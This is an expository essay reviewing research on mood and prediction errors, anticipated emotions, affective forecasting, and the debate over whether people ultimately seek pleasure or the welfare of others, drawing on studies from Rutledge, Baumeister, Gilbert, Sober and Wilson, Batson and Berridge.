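The largest recent study, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), had 2,043 participants, 1,142 of whom did a gambling task. In every group that did the task, the prediction error had a larger weight than the expected value, as Rutledge and colleagues had also found. The moods of people with more depression-specific symptoms responded less to prediction errors. Among people who weren't patients, the moods of those with more anxiety-specific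 symptoms responded more.

Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, got a different result. Their 163 volunteers did one or more of three tasks: a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz and a set of puzzles with no single right answer, so the experimenters could decide in advance when to say "correct". People's moods rose after good outcomes in all three tasks, but the model that best explained their moods used only the outcomes, not what people had expected. In the puzzle task, for example, the average correlation with mood was 0.24 for recent outcomes and 0.16 for recent prediction errors.

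In Rutledge's equation, this would mean that the weights on expected value and prediction error were equal. The conflict may be partly due to how expectations were measured. Carrillo and colleagues had to estimate what people expected from other people's scores in the quiz, and from their own stated confidence in the puzzles. If these estimates were poor, expectations would appear to matter less than they do. Poor estimates can't explain the lottery result, because the expected value was easy to calculate, but only 54 people took part in the lottery. They also made another decision between seeing each outcome and rating their mood, which may have blunted any surprise.

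The study also casts doubt on the second half of the momentum theory. The best model included an effect of mood on how outcomes seemed, but its average size was no different from zero. Carrillo and colleagues warn that the effect is hard to estimate from ratings, so it may exist in some people and not others.

Researchers also disagree about which past events affect mood most. Rutledge's equation gives recent events the most weight, but *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (2021) found that early outcomes affected mood more than later ones in its tasks. One possible reason is that first experiences set the standard by which people judge later ones.

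It is well established that outcomes affect how people feel. There is good evidence that expectations also matter for gambles with known odds and for exam grades, but the evidence for other tasks is weaker. Even in the gambling experiments, the claim that happiness simply *is* a prediction error goes well beyond the evidence.

### The link with dopamine

Much of the interest in prediction errors comes from recordings of brain cells that release dopamine. These cells fire more when an animal gets a better reward than it expected and less when it gets a worse one, and their firing barely changes when it gets a reward it fully expected. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the cells signal a prediction error like δ.

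The theory that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward is still the leading one, though it now has competitors. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its cause. Lechen Qian and colleagues compared the theories in 2025 by giving mice extra rewards that made an odour a less useful predictor. The odour triggered less dopamine if the extra rewards came without warning, but not if another cue came before them. The prediction-error theory can explain this result if mice also learn what to expect between trials, but the result is harder to reconcile with Jeong's theory. Also in 2025, Greenstreet and colleagues reported that dopamine in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, signals how unusual an action is, whatever reward it brings. Some dopamine signals may therefore be errors in predicting something other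 than reward.

The evidence that dopamine prediction errors cause happiness is weaker. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, which receives many dopamine signals, predicted how happy people would say they were. But they found no significant evidence that this activity explained the effect of events on happiness, and they cite a study in which a drug that increases dopamine didn't improve healthy people's moods. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a later experiment in which such a drug made people's happiness respond more strongly to prediction errors. The brain could use dopamine to learn about rewards, and feelings could follow similar errors, without dopamine causing happiness.

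### Feeling good when errors shrink

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions or to guide action. These errors measure the mismatch between predicted and actual input, whereas the reward prediction error δ has a sign that shows whether there was more reward than expected, which is good, or less, which is bad. For example, a dog barking more loudly than someone expected produces a sensory prediction error, but the extra loudness is neither good nor bad in itself.

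*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* notes that studies of perception suggest a connection between successful prediction and positive affect. But the simple theory that accurate predictions feel good and prediction errors feel bad is incomplete, because it implies that nobody enjoys surprises and that the most pleasant place to be is a dark, silent room where nothing happens.

Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli offered a better theory in 2013. They proposed that valence depends on how fast the mismatch is changing:

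valence = −dF/dt

F is free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly the brain's model of the world fits its sensory input. Valence is −dF/dt, the rate at which F is falling. Suppose a woman hears a crash downstairs at night, and her free energy rises from 2 to 8 over three seconds. Her valence during those seconds is −2. Then she remembers the cat, and F drops back to 2 in one second, which makes her valence 6. Her relief is more intense than her alarm was, but shorter.

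Joffily and Coricelli use the change in this rate to distinguish other feelings, such as hope, fear and disappointment. They also propose that valence adjusts how fast the agent learns. When the fit is getting worse, the agent's model is probably out of date, so negative valence speeds up learning. Positive valence slows learning down when the fit is improving.

Sander Van de Cruys developed a similar theory in 2017, and added that people expect their errors to shrink at a certain rate. *Mastering uncertainty* applies this idea to video games. On this account, a player feels good when her errors are shrinking faster than she expected and bad when they are shrinking more slowly. This could explain why people enjoy games they might lose. A player has no errors to reduce in a game that is too easy, and can't reduce them in one that is impossible.

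In 2021, Casper Hesp and colleagues simulated an agent that had to find a reward in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The agent had a version of valence that depended on its confidence in its own model for choosing actions. While the reward stayed in the same place, the agent grew more confident and its valence became positive. When the experimenters moved the reward, its confidence and valence fell. Valence also affected how confidently the agent acted next, so a run of failures made it more cautious. The simulation shows that such a signal could be useful, but not that the agent felt anything or that human feelings work this way.

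### Pain that someone saw coming

A woman who has had the same dental treatment many times correctly predicts when, where, and how much it will hurt. If pain felt bad because of a prediction error, her pain should not feel bad, but it does.

Daswani and Leike have an answer, because they don't treat pain as a prediction error. In their terms, the treatment is a negative reward that she fully expected, so her happiness is unchanged, though the pain is no less bad. This is plausible, but they take rewards as given, so they don't explain why some feel good and others bad. Their theory is about elation and disappointment, and it doesn't explain why the cook's burn hurt.

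The objection is more serious for predictive-processing theories, which try to explain valence itself. Their defenders can reply that some of the body's expectations are fixed. The body "expects" a temperature of about 37°C and undamaged tissue, and experience doesn't revise these expectations. The woman may know exactly what the dentist's drill will do, but her body still predicts an intact tooth. On this view, the drilling hurts because it violates this fixed prediction, and her conscious forecast doesn't remove the error.

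This reply fits Cabanac's finding that warmth on the skin is pleasant mainly to people who are too cold. Warmth would reduce the mismatch in a cold person, but someone already warm would have none to reduce.

But fixed expectations don't explain why an error keeps growing, only why it stays large. If a person's injured back hurts as much today as it did yesterday, her F is high but isn't changing, so her valence should be zero on Joffily and Coricelli's formula, although constant pain is usually awful. Van de Cruys's version does better, because she might expect the error to shrink as the injury heals, and feel bad when it doesn't. After ten years of back pain, however, she will have stopped expecting that. The theory can explain why her back still feels bad only if her body never stops expecting the error to shrink, whatever she has learned.

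When predictive processing explains pain as a departure from a fixed expectation, "expectation" seems to mean something closer to "requirement". A thermostat set to 20°C switches on the heating when the room is colder than that, without predicting that the room will be at 20°C. Defenders of predictive processing may reply that a requirement is just a fixed prediction that the body acts to make true. But the same mathematics would describe a body that had goals and measured its distance from them, and pain would then indicate an unmet goal rather than a failed prediction.

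## Emotions as forecasts of future feelings

Weeks after her burn, the cook still checks the dial before she reaches across the stove, though her hand no longer hurts. If a feeling guides her now, it may be one she only expects to have if she touches a hot ring. Psychologists call this an anticipated emotion, and some think emotions influence behaviour mainly in this way. An anticipated emotion is itself what the person predicts, whereas in the theories of happiness as an error, the feeling depends on how wrong the agent's prediction of reward was.

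An anticipated emotion is different from a feeling someone has now about the future. A man waiting for a biopsy result may already be frightened, but his anticipated emotion is the devastation he predicts he would feel if the news were bad.

### Emotion as feedback

Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2007) argue in *How Emotion Shapes Behavior* that emotions only occasionally cause behaviour directly, and that this isn't what emotions are for. Their view differs from the common assumption that fear makes people run away and anger makes them fight. The paper distinguishes conscious emotions, which build up slowly and usually involve bodily arousal, from automatic affect, a quick feeling of liking or disliking that a person may not notice.

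Suppose a man makes a joke about divorce at a dinner, and a friend whose marriage has just ended goes home upset. The man's guilt comes too late to change what he did, but it makes him go over the evening and think about what he should have said instead. He draws a lesson, which Baumeister and colleagues describe as a rule of the form "if this happens, do that". The episode also leaves a memory trace that links such jokes with feeling bad.

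At another dinner a year later, a similar joke occurs to him. The trace produces a twinge of guilt. If he has time, he also imagines telling the joke and expects to feel awful afterwards. He keeps quiet, without having to go through the full guilt he felt the first time.

Baumeister and colleagues summarise this as behaviour pursuing emotion. They acknowledge that without anticipation, theirs would be just another theory of learning by reinforcement. On Garson's reinforcement hedonism, for example, guilt could weaken the man's desire to tell such jokes without his ever thinking about guilt. If he can anticipate guilt, he may also stay quiet *in order* not to feel it.

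They argue against the direct view partly on the grounds that conscious fear is too slow. Someone who meets a tiger has to recognise it, become aroused and notice the arousal before he is consciously afraid, which they think takes at least seconds. Automatic affect takes about a tenth of a second, so he may already be running before he feels afraid. They also point out that emotions often lead to no action, as when people sit through a film that terrifies them, and that knowing someone is afraid isn't enough to predict whether she will sell her shares, listen to the weather forecast or start running.

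The last argument is weaker than it looks, because an emotion could give someone a goal, such as getting to safety, and leave her to work out how to achieve it. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues take a similar view in *On emotion specificity in decision making*, where they treat emotions as motivational processes and think that each has clear and fairly predictable effects on behavior. If they are right, fear motivates both the frightened people who sell shares and the frightened people who run.

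Guilt is a better case for the feedback theory. In one study, people asked about their feelings during everyday life reported weak twinges of guilt for about two hours a day but strong guilt for only a few minutes a week. If guilt keeps people from hurting their friends, strong guilt can hardly be the main reason, because people feel it so rarely.

### Frozen moods

Sad people sometimes help others more than people in a neutral mood do. Sadness might make people helpful directly, or they might help because they expect helping to cheer them up. Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini (1984) tested these explanations by putting people in a happy, neutral or sad mood and giving them a placebo. They told half of each group that the drug would keep their mood from changing for a while, then gave everyone a chance to help.

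Sad participants helped more than neutral ones only if they thought their moods could change. Among people who thought a drug had frozen their moods, the sad participants helped least. We would expect this if they were helping in order to feel better, but not if sadness simply made them helpful.

Unlike the sad participants, the happy ones helped more than neutral participants whether or not they thought their moods were frozen, so they don't seem to have been helping to stay happy. Manucia and colleagues concluded that their helpfulness was a side effect of being happy. Their current mood influenced their behaviour without their pursuing a feeling, which limits how far we can generalise from the sad participants.

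Later experiments with frozen moods had similar results for other negative emotions. Sad people ate more biscuits than others, unless the experimenters had told them eating wouldn't change their mood. People angered by an insult behaved more aggressively, unless they had taken a pill they thought would freeze their mood. Baumeister co-authored both papers, so they aren't independent support for his theory. Another possible explanation for all these results is that learning a bad mood will last makes someone feel helpless and less inclined to do anything, whereas the same news wouldn't bother someone in a neutral or happy mood.

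Researchers have also disputed whether sadness makes people more helpful. In 1987, Michael Carlson and Norman Miller combined many earlier studies and found that guilt was linked to helping but sadness wasn't. Cialdini and Fultz challenged their methods and conclusions in *Interpreting the Negative Mood-Helping Literature via "Mega"-Analysis* (1990), and Miller and Carlson replied.

Dempsey and Mann (2017), in *Guilt, Shame, Sympathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, side with Miller and Carlson and report that they also failed to find an effect in their own experiment. They rigged some computers to break while students were using them, then asked the students to fill in an extra questionnaire as a favour. Of the students whose computers worked, 32% helped, compared with 48% of those who seemed to have broken one while alone, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.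 However, the students who "broke" a computer rated their guilt at only 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly more than the others, so the experiment is weak evidence about what guilty people do.

The most recent evidence suggests a small effect. Fan and Cheng (2026), in *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior*, combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found a correlation of 0.13 between sadness and helping, so sadness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how much people help. The explanation based on the frozen-mood experiment may be correct, but sad people's tendency to help more is weak.

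### Counting significant results

DeWall, Baumeister and other researchers later compared the two theories across many studies of social behaviour and judgement. *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016) reports that 22% of the tests of current emotion were statistically significant, compared with 87% of the tests of anticipated emotion.

Counting significant results is a poor way to measure an effect, because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. A study of 100 people would detect a correlation of 0.13, the size that Fan and Cheng found for sadness, only about a quarter of the time. So the 22% of tests that were significant is roughly what we would expect if current emotions had small but real effects and researchers used samples of that size. If current emotions had no effects, only about 5% of the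 tests should have been significant.

The 87% figure is based on few tests of anticipated emotion, and researchers may not have published the ones that failed. DeWall and colleagues call this part of their findings preliminary.

Experiments that compare the two kinds of emotion directly are more informative. Baumeister and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by René Richard and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to think either about their current feelings towards unsafe sex or about how they would feel after having it. Those who thought about their later feelings took fewer sexual risks over the following months, while thinking about current feelings had no effect. Because the assignment was random, anticipating the feelings probably changed what people did. But imagining how they would feel afterwards may also have reminded them of pregnancy and disease.

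### The prize that someone missed

The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues proposed a more precise account of anticipated emotion in the late 1990s, called decision affect theory. According to the theory, how someone feels about the outcome of a gamble depends on what she got, what she could have got instead, and how surprising the outcome was. For a gamble with two possible outcomes, a simplified version is:

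feeling = u(got) + w × [u(got) − u(missed)] × (1 − p)

Here u is how much an outcome is worth to her, p is the probability she gave to the outcome she got, and w is the weight she gives to the comparison. The weight can be larger when she is disappointed than when she is pleased.

Suppose a woman wins £10. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that each pound is worth 1 to her, and that w is 0.4 when she gets the better outcome and 0.8 when she gets the worse one. These weights are invented, but they show how the theory works:

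| She wins | She could have won | Chance of winning £10 | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £0 | 50% | 12 |
| £10 | £0 | 10% | 13.6 |
| £10 | £50 | 50% | −6 |
| £10 | £50 | 90% | 6.8 |

Winning £10 pleases someone if the alternative was nothing, but disappoints her if she had an even chance of £50, though less so if that chance was slim. Even a loss can feel good. If she had a 90% chance of losing £50 and loses only £10, her feeling is −10 + 0.4 × 40 × 0.9, or 4.4.

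The comparison in the formula is closely related to the reward prediction error. With two outcomes, [u(got) − u(missed)] × (1 − p) is exactly the difference between what she got and the average value of the gamble. Mellers and colleagues also claim that people forecast these feelings before they choose. On this account, people imagine how each outcome would feel, weight each feeling by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest average.

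Suppose the woman can have £28 for certain or an even chance of £10 or £50. The gamble is worth £30 on average. But she expects a feeling of −6 if she gets £10 and 58 if she gets £50, which averages 26, so she takes the £28. If she gave disappointment and elation the same weight, they would cancel out, and the gamble's average feeling would also be 30. In this version of the theory, anticipated disappointment changes her choice only because it counts for more than anticipated elation.

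There is some evidence that disappointment counts for more than pleasant surprise. *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* notes that students reacted more strongly to marks that were lower than expected than to marks that were higher. Mellers and colleagues also allowed for regret, which arises when someone learns what she would have got from the gamble she turned down.

Researchers found that people's ratings of how outcomes felt predicted many of their choices between gambles. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that people were forecasting their feelings. Someone who dislikes risk will tend to avoid gambles and to be upset when she loses one, even if she never considers beforehand how losing would feel.

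### Errors in predicting an emotion

People's forecasts of their own feelings can be wrong. Joseph Heffner, Jae-Young Son and Oriel FeldmanHall (2021) tested whether these mistakes affect behaviour separately from mistakes in predicting how much money they will get. In their main task, another player proposed how to divide a sum of money. The participant could accept the offer or punish the other player by rejecting it, in which case neither got anything. Before seeing each offer, participants predicted how much they would get and how they would feel. They then saw the offer, reported how they actually felt, and decided whether to accept it.

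This gave the researchers two prediction errors for each decision. Someone might expect $3 out of $10 and predict mild annoyance. If she gets $3 and finds it insulting, her reward prediction error is zero, but her emotion prediction error is negative because she feels worse than she predicted.

Across four studies with 1,016 participants, both kinds of error helped predict whether people would punish the other player, and errors about emotion had the stronger effect. People who reported significant symptoms of depression used errors about emotion less than other participants did, but used errors about money just as much.

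The results show that money alone doesn't explain these decisions. But the results don't fit the feedback theory perfectly, because the emotion prediction error depends partly on how the participant feels just before deciding. If a participant rejects an offer because it made her angrier than she expected, her current anger matters as well as her forecast. Baumeister and colleagues could reply that she rejects it because she expects revenge to make her feel better.

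It is also hard to tell whether the feeling caused the decision, because the researchers didn't change participants' feelings independently of the offers. A participant who judged an offer unfair would probably feel insulted and reject it. Her rating of her feelings might simply measure that judgement better than the dollar amount does.

### Bodily warnings and the Iowa gambling task

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that people also get warnings from their bodies. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, good and bad experiences become associated with bodily reactions, such as a racing heart or a tightening stomach. When someone considers doing something similar again, her body or brain reproduces part of the reaction, which steers her towards or away from the action. Baumeister and colleagues treat these markers as an example of the trace an emotion leaves.

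The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, in which people repeatedly pick cards from four decks. In the standard version, every card wins $100 in two decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry losses. For every ten cards, these losses total $1,250 in each $100 deck and $250 in each $50 deck. Ten cards from a $100 deck therefore lose $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck gain $250. Nobody tells the players this, so they have to learn it by playing.

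In 1997, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues compared ten healthy players with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the lower front of the brain. They measured how much both groups' skin sweated and paused the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. The healthy players began to sweat more before picking from the bad decks, and started to avoid them before they could explain why. The patients showed no such reaction and kept picking from the bad decks, even though some eventually worked out which decks were bad.

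Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide people before conscious knowledge does. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) suspected that the players knew more than they had revealed in answer to the original broad questions about what was going on in the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and say what they expected to win or lose from it. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices, and their reports about the decks were often better than their play.

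This removes the main reason to think the players relied on unconscious signals, but it doesn't show that bodily signals play no part. Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis doesn't require the signals to act before people know anything, and pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway.

Other experiments suggest a different explanation for the patients' behaviour. The bad decks look better at first because their large losses come later, so players have to overcome an early preference for them. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with similar damage played about as well as healthy people. The original patients may have had trouble changing their minds rather than trouble feeling warnings.

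The sweating is ambiguous as well. In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before picking from the good decks, but still picked from them. So sweating may reflect how much money is at stake rather than whether a choice is bad. Results from the Iowa task are still consistent with Damasio's hypothesis, but they are much weaker evidence for it than they first appeared.

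### How good are the forecasts?

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings affective forecasting. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues have argued since the 1990s that people are rather bad at it. In one of their studies, university lecturers without permanent posts expected to be miserable for a long time if they were denied tenure, but those who were turned down got over it fairly quickly. In another, students expected to be much happier in a desirable hall of residence than in an undesirable one, but a year later the residents of both were equally happy.

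Gilbert and Wilson give two main explanations. People who imagine an event tend to forget what else will be happening in their lives. A lecturer who pictures losing her job doesn't picture her daughter's birthday the following week. People also underestimate how good they are at making the best of things. If she does lose the job, the lecturer may soon decide that the department was unbearable and that she is better off elsewhere.

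Baumeister and colleagues think this pattern fits their theory well. If the lecturers had expected to be only slightly disappointed, they might not have worked so hard for tenure. Once the decision was made, lasting misery would do them no good. It would therefore be useful for people to expect strong feelings and then recover from them quickly. The explanation is ingenious but easy to construct after the fact. If people had forecast their feelings accurately, Baumeister and colleagues could have argued that accurate forecasts are the most useful kind.

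Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the overestimation came from how researchers had asked their questions. Suppose a woman's candidate is about to lose an election, and a researcher asks how unhappy she will be a month later. She probably takes this to mean how unhappy she will be about the election, and says 8 out of 10. A month later, the researcher asks only how unhappy she is in general. She has a new puppy, so she says 3, and seems to have overestimated by 5 points. But if the researcher had asked how unhappy she was about the election, she might well have said 8.

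Levine and colleagues found that people accurately predicted the intensity of their feelings about an event. People overestimated only when they predicted how they would feel in general and later reported their feelings without reference to the event. Most participants had misunderstood the question about general feelings, and clearer wording significantly reduced the overestimation.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the bias was "alive and well", and disputed how Levine and colleagues had selected and interpreted the evidence. Asking a clearer question reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and misunderstanding the question can't easily explain why people overestimate how long an event will affect their lives.

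Later work suggests that each side was right about a different kind of forecast. In 2019, Heather Lench, Levine and colleagues studied 643 students who were waiting for exam grades and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. People were fairly good at predicting how strongly they would feel about the result. They were worse at predicting how often they would have those feelings and their overall mood, and they overestimated the effect on their mood by more as time passed.

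The difference matters for decisions. Someone choosing a flat needs to know what her mood will be like on ordinary evenings over the next five years, when she will seldom be thinking about the view, and people are bad at predicting this. But a man deciding whether to tell a cruel joke needs to know only roughly how guilty he would feel when he thought about it, and he can probably predict that quite well.

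### Does a forecast make the feeling the goal?

When people base a choice on how they expect to feel, that feeling may not be their goal. A mother deciding whether to vaccinate her child may imagine how terrible she would feel if he caught measles. She may want to avoid that feeling, or she may be using it to estimate how much his health matters to her.

One way to tell these apart is to change the feeling and leave the outcome alone. Suppose a doctor offers the mother a pill that would prevent her from feeling any regret if her child became ill. If she wanted only to avoid regret, she could take the pill and skip the vaccination, but few parents would do that. The frozen-mood experiment used the same idea and found the opposite result. Sad people stopped being unusually helpful once they thought their mood couldn't improve, so they seem to have been helping in order to feel better.

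Studies of regret also suggest that feelings are sometimes the goal. In 1996, Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a safer gamble and a riskier one, and told some of them they would learn the result of one of the gambles whichever they chose. This made people more likely to choose that gamble. Learning the result couldn't affect their winnings, but it could affect how much they regretted their choice.

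A study of lottery tickets seems to support the same conclusion, though its results have another possible explanation. According to Baumeister and colleagues, Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter offered people a little money to swap their ticket for another with the same chance of winning. Fewer than half agreed, but about 90% agreed to swap a pen for an identical one. People may have kept their tickets because they imagined how they would feel if the ticket they gave away won. But Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich found in 2007 that people tend to think a ticket is more likely to win once they have given it away. Some people may therefore have refused because they wanted the prize and thought swapping would lower their chance of winning it.

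The accuracy of a forecast also matters differently depending on whether feelings are ultimate goals or signals. If a lecturer works for ten years only to avoid the misery of being denied tenure, and that misery would have lasted a month, the effort was not worth it. If she wants tenure because she loves her research, her dread was a sign of how much she cared about it. She may then have been right to work for tenure even though she overestimated how long she would be miserable without it.

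## Whether agents want the feeling or what it points to

Someone who climbs a tree for honey gets both sweetness and energy, so we can't tell from her behaviour which she wants. Most behaviour is ambiguous in this way, since food usually tastes good and a parent who comforts a crying child usually feels better too. To find out what someone ultimately wants, we need cases in which she can get the feeling without its usual object, or the object without the feeling.

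In one thought experiment, a mother has to go away for ten years and will hear about her daughter only through written reports. She must choose whether her daughter will thrive while the reports falsely say she is miserable, or be miserable while the reports say she is thriving. She will then forget having made the choice. If she ultimately wants only to feel good, she should choose the good reports. If she also wants her daughter to thrive for its own sake, she may well choose the bad reports, as most parents presumably would.

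A motivational hedonist can reply that the mother couldn't bear the thought of condemning her daughter to misery, and chose the miserable reports to escape that thought. Hedonism then becomes a theory about how people feel while they are choosing, rather than about the feelings they expect to have later. This version is much harder to test, because a hedonist can explain any choice by saying the alternative felt worse to think about.

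### Which parent would look after a child better?

Sober and Wilson tried to make progress by asking which motives natural selection would have favoured. Human children need years of care, and parents who don't provide it are unlikely to have grandchildren. In their book *Unto Others* (1998), they compare three kinds of parent:

- **The hedonist** wants only her own pleasure and freedom from pain, but feels good when her children do well and bad when they don't.
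- **The altruist** wants her children to do well for its own sake.
- **The pluralist** has both kinds of ultimate desire.

Sober and Wilson judge these designs by availability, reliability and energy use. Selection can favour a design only if it already exists in the population. Other things being equal, it should favour the design that gets children looked after most reliably and uses the least energy. Sober and Wilson see no difference between the hedonist and the altruist in availability or energy use, so their argument depends on reliability. Garson explains that both have the same machinery of beliefs and desires, and that thinking "you eat ice cream" takes no more energy than thinking "I eat ice cream".

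Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, compares what would lead an altruistic parent and a hedonistic parent to help a child who needs help. The altruist sees the need and works out which action would help most, and her ultimate desire to help leads her to do it. The hedonist also needs beliefs that connect her child's welfare with her own feelings. In what Stich calls "future pain hedonism", she believes that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. In "current pain hedonism", she already feels bad, knows that this is because her child needs help, and believes that helping will make the feeling stop.

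Sober and Wilson argue that the hedonist's extra step will sometimes fail. As an invented example, suppose each step works 95% of the time. If the altruist needs one step, from believing that her child needs help to helping, she helps 95% of the time. If the hedonist needs two, from the belief to distress and from distress to helping, she helps about 90% of the time. A pluralist with both routes would help about 99.5% of the time if the routes failed independently. Sober and Wilson therefore think that the altruist is more reliable than the hedonist, and that the pluralist may be the most reliable of the three.

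Sober and Wilson point out that the hedonist must also get more pleasure from her children's welfare than from chocolate ice cream or a head massage, which would take some "tricky engineering".

Stich replies that selection has managed this kind of engineering before. It gave people fear, rather than an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, and fear has to be far stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Edouard Machery adds that the altruist needs some engineering too, because her desire to help her child has to outweigh her other ultimate desires. The pluralist's second route is a backup system, but backups use a lot of resources, and people have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson don't show that a backup for parental care would have been worth the resources.

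Stich takes their remaining argument more seriously. A desire that depends on a belief can disappear when the belief does. Suppose a hedonistic father gets up for his baby every night because he believes it will make him feel better, and after a month notices that it mostly exhausts him. He may at first decide that he has been helping in the wrong way. But if he stops believing that helping will make him feel better, he will have no reason to get up. An altruistic father doesn't need the belief, so bad nights can't undermine his desire in this way.

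### A belief that evidence can't shift

Stich thinks that a hedonist could be just as reliable if the connection with her feelings wasn't an ordinary belief. The mind seems to contain "sub-doxastic" states, which play some of the roles of beliefs but hardly respond to evidence. On Noam Chomsky's theory, people speak according to grammatical rules they can't state, and someone who is mistaken about these rules still speaks as before. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke propose that young children have innate assumptions about objects and numbers, which persist even after the children learn better theories.

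If a parent had a fixed assumption of this kind that neglecting her child would feel bad, no number of bad nights would change it. She would look after her child as dependably as an altruist, but only for the sake of her own feelings. Stich concludes that the evolutionary argument doesn't rule out such parents, though he doesn't claim that real parents are like this.

Garson replies that Stich's parent is still slightly less reliable than the altruist. She needs an ultimate desire for her own welfare, the fixed assumption, and the desire to help that these produce, while the altruist needs only an ultimate desire to help. A mutation could stop the assumption from developing, and even small differences in fitness can have large effects over many generations. But this comparison seems unfair to the hedonist, because everyone in the debate accepts that parents want pleasure for themselves. Selection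 only had to add either the fixed assumption or an ultimate desire to help, and a mutation could prevent either.

The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich in 2011, and later argued that altruism takes less time and attention than hedonism, because someone who cares directly about others can decide how to help without working out how each option would make her feel. This argument is more promising than counting parts, but its strength depends on how much the hedonist has to work out. That may not be much if she has a fixed assumption that whatever helps her child will feel best.

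Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, suggest that selection favours different kinds of altruism in different conditions. If a desire to help is useful across many generations, animals don't need to learn it, and selection can favour altruists who want to help others at least partly for the others' sake. If animals do better by learning when to help, selection can favour desires that exist for the helper's benefit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a desire that someone has because of past rewards can still be an ultimate desire for another person's welfare. Piccinini and Schulz count such a desire as altruism with a selfish source. Similarly, Garson's reinforcement hedonism allows pleasure to sustain unselfish desires.

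John Lemos also examined Sober and Wilson's argument and found it too weak in its current form to refute hedonism. The simulations by Singh and colleagues raise a further doubt, because the best goals for their agents depended on how well the agents could learn and plan. Which parent is more reliable may similarly depend on unknown facts about ancestral minds.

### Could psychologists settle it instead?

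Sober and Wilson turned to evolution partly because they thought psychological experiments couldn't settle the question. In *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, Brunero (2002) describes their view that an egoist can always explain helpful behaviour by inventing an internal reward, a psychological benefit the helper gets from helping.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman found it hard to reconcile Sober and Wilson's claim that no experiment could refute hedonism with their evolutionary argument. To support the claim, they would need a general method for turning any account of people's motives into a hedonistic one that fits the same evidence. But applying that method to their altruistic parent would produce a hedonist who behaved identically and looked after her children just as well, so selection couldn't favour the altruist for being more reliable. If there is no such method,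 some behaviour should distinguish the two parents, and psychologists can look for it.

The psychologist Daniel Batson thinks experiments have shown that people sometimes help others for the others' sake, and not just to relieve their own distress. In a study he and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine, who was really an actor, appear to receive painful electric shocks. They could offer to take her place. If they didn't, some had to watch only two of the ten trials, while others had to watch all ten. To vary how much empathy the students felt, the experimenters told some that Elaine's values and interests were much like theirs and told the rest that she was very different.

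| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% helped | 64% helped |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% helped | 82% helped |

The students who thought Elaine was different mostly helped only if they couldn't leave, which suggests that they wanted to end their own discomfort. Those who thought she was similar nearly all helped, even when they could have left and stopped watching her pain. Each group had only 11 students, but Batson later ran many other experiments. In one, people who felt strong empathy helped just as much when they knew they would never hear whether their help had worked, so they don't seem to have helped for the pleasure of hearing good news.

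Sober and Wilson suggested other internal rewards that might explain the results, but Batson replied that experimenters had already ruled those out. His evidence makes several specific hedonistic explanations unlikely. It can't rule out that empathy made the thought of leaving Elaine unbearable, but a hedonist who says this would have to explain how to test it.

### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues study two processes they call "wanting" and "liking". They keep the quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. "Liking" is a reaction to a pleasant thing when it arrives. Rats and babies lick their lips and stick out their tongues when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. A rat's reactions also change with hunger, so experimenters can use them to estimate how much it enjoys a taste. "Wanting" is the pull of a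 reward, or of a cue the animal associates with it.

If a rat pursued things only because it enjoyed them, its "wanting" should rise and fall with its "liking". In several experiments it didn't:

- Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed almost all the dopamine in part of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they reacted to sugar in their mouths as other rats do.
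- Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated a region of the hypothalamus that makes rats eat. The rats ate much more during the stimulation, but their reactions to sugar showed no increase in "liking".
- In 2020, Shelley Warlow and colleagues stimulated some rats' amygdalas whenever they approached a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept going back to the rod and touching it.

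In 2013, Berridge and Mike Robinson published an experiment that bears on whether the pull depends on expected pleasure. Rats learned that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They hated the water and stayed away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made them crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats hurried over and nibbled it, although they had never had a pleasant experience with it and hadn't tasted the salt in their new state. If they had relied on their memories of how the salt had felt, they would have stayed away.

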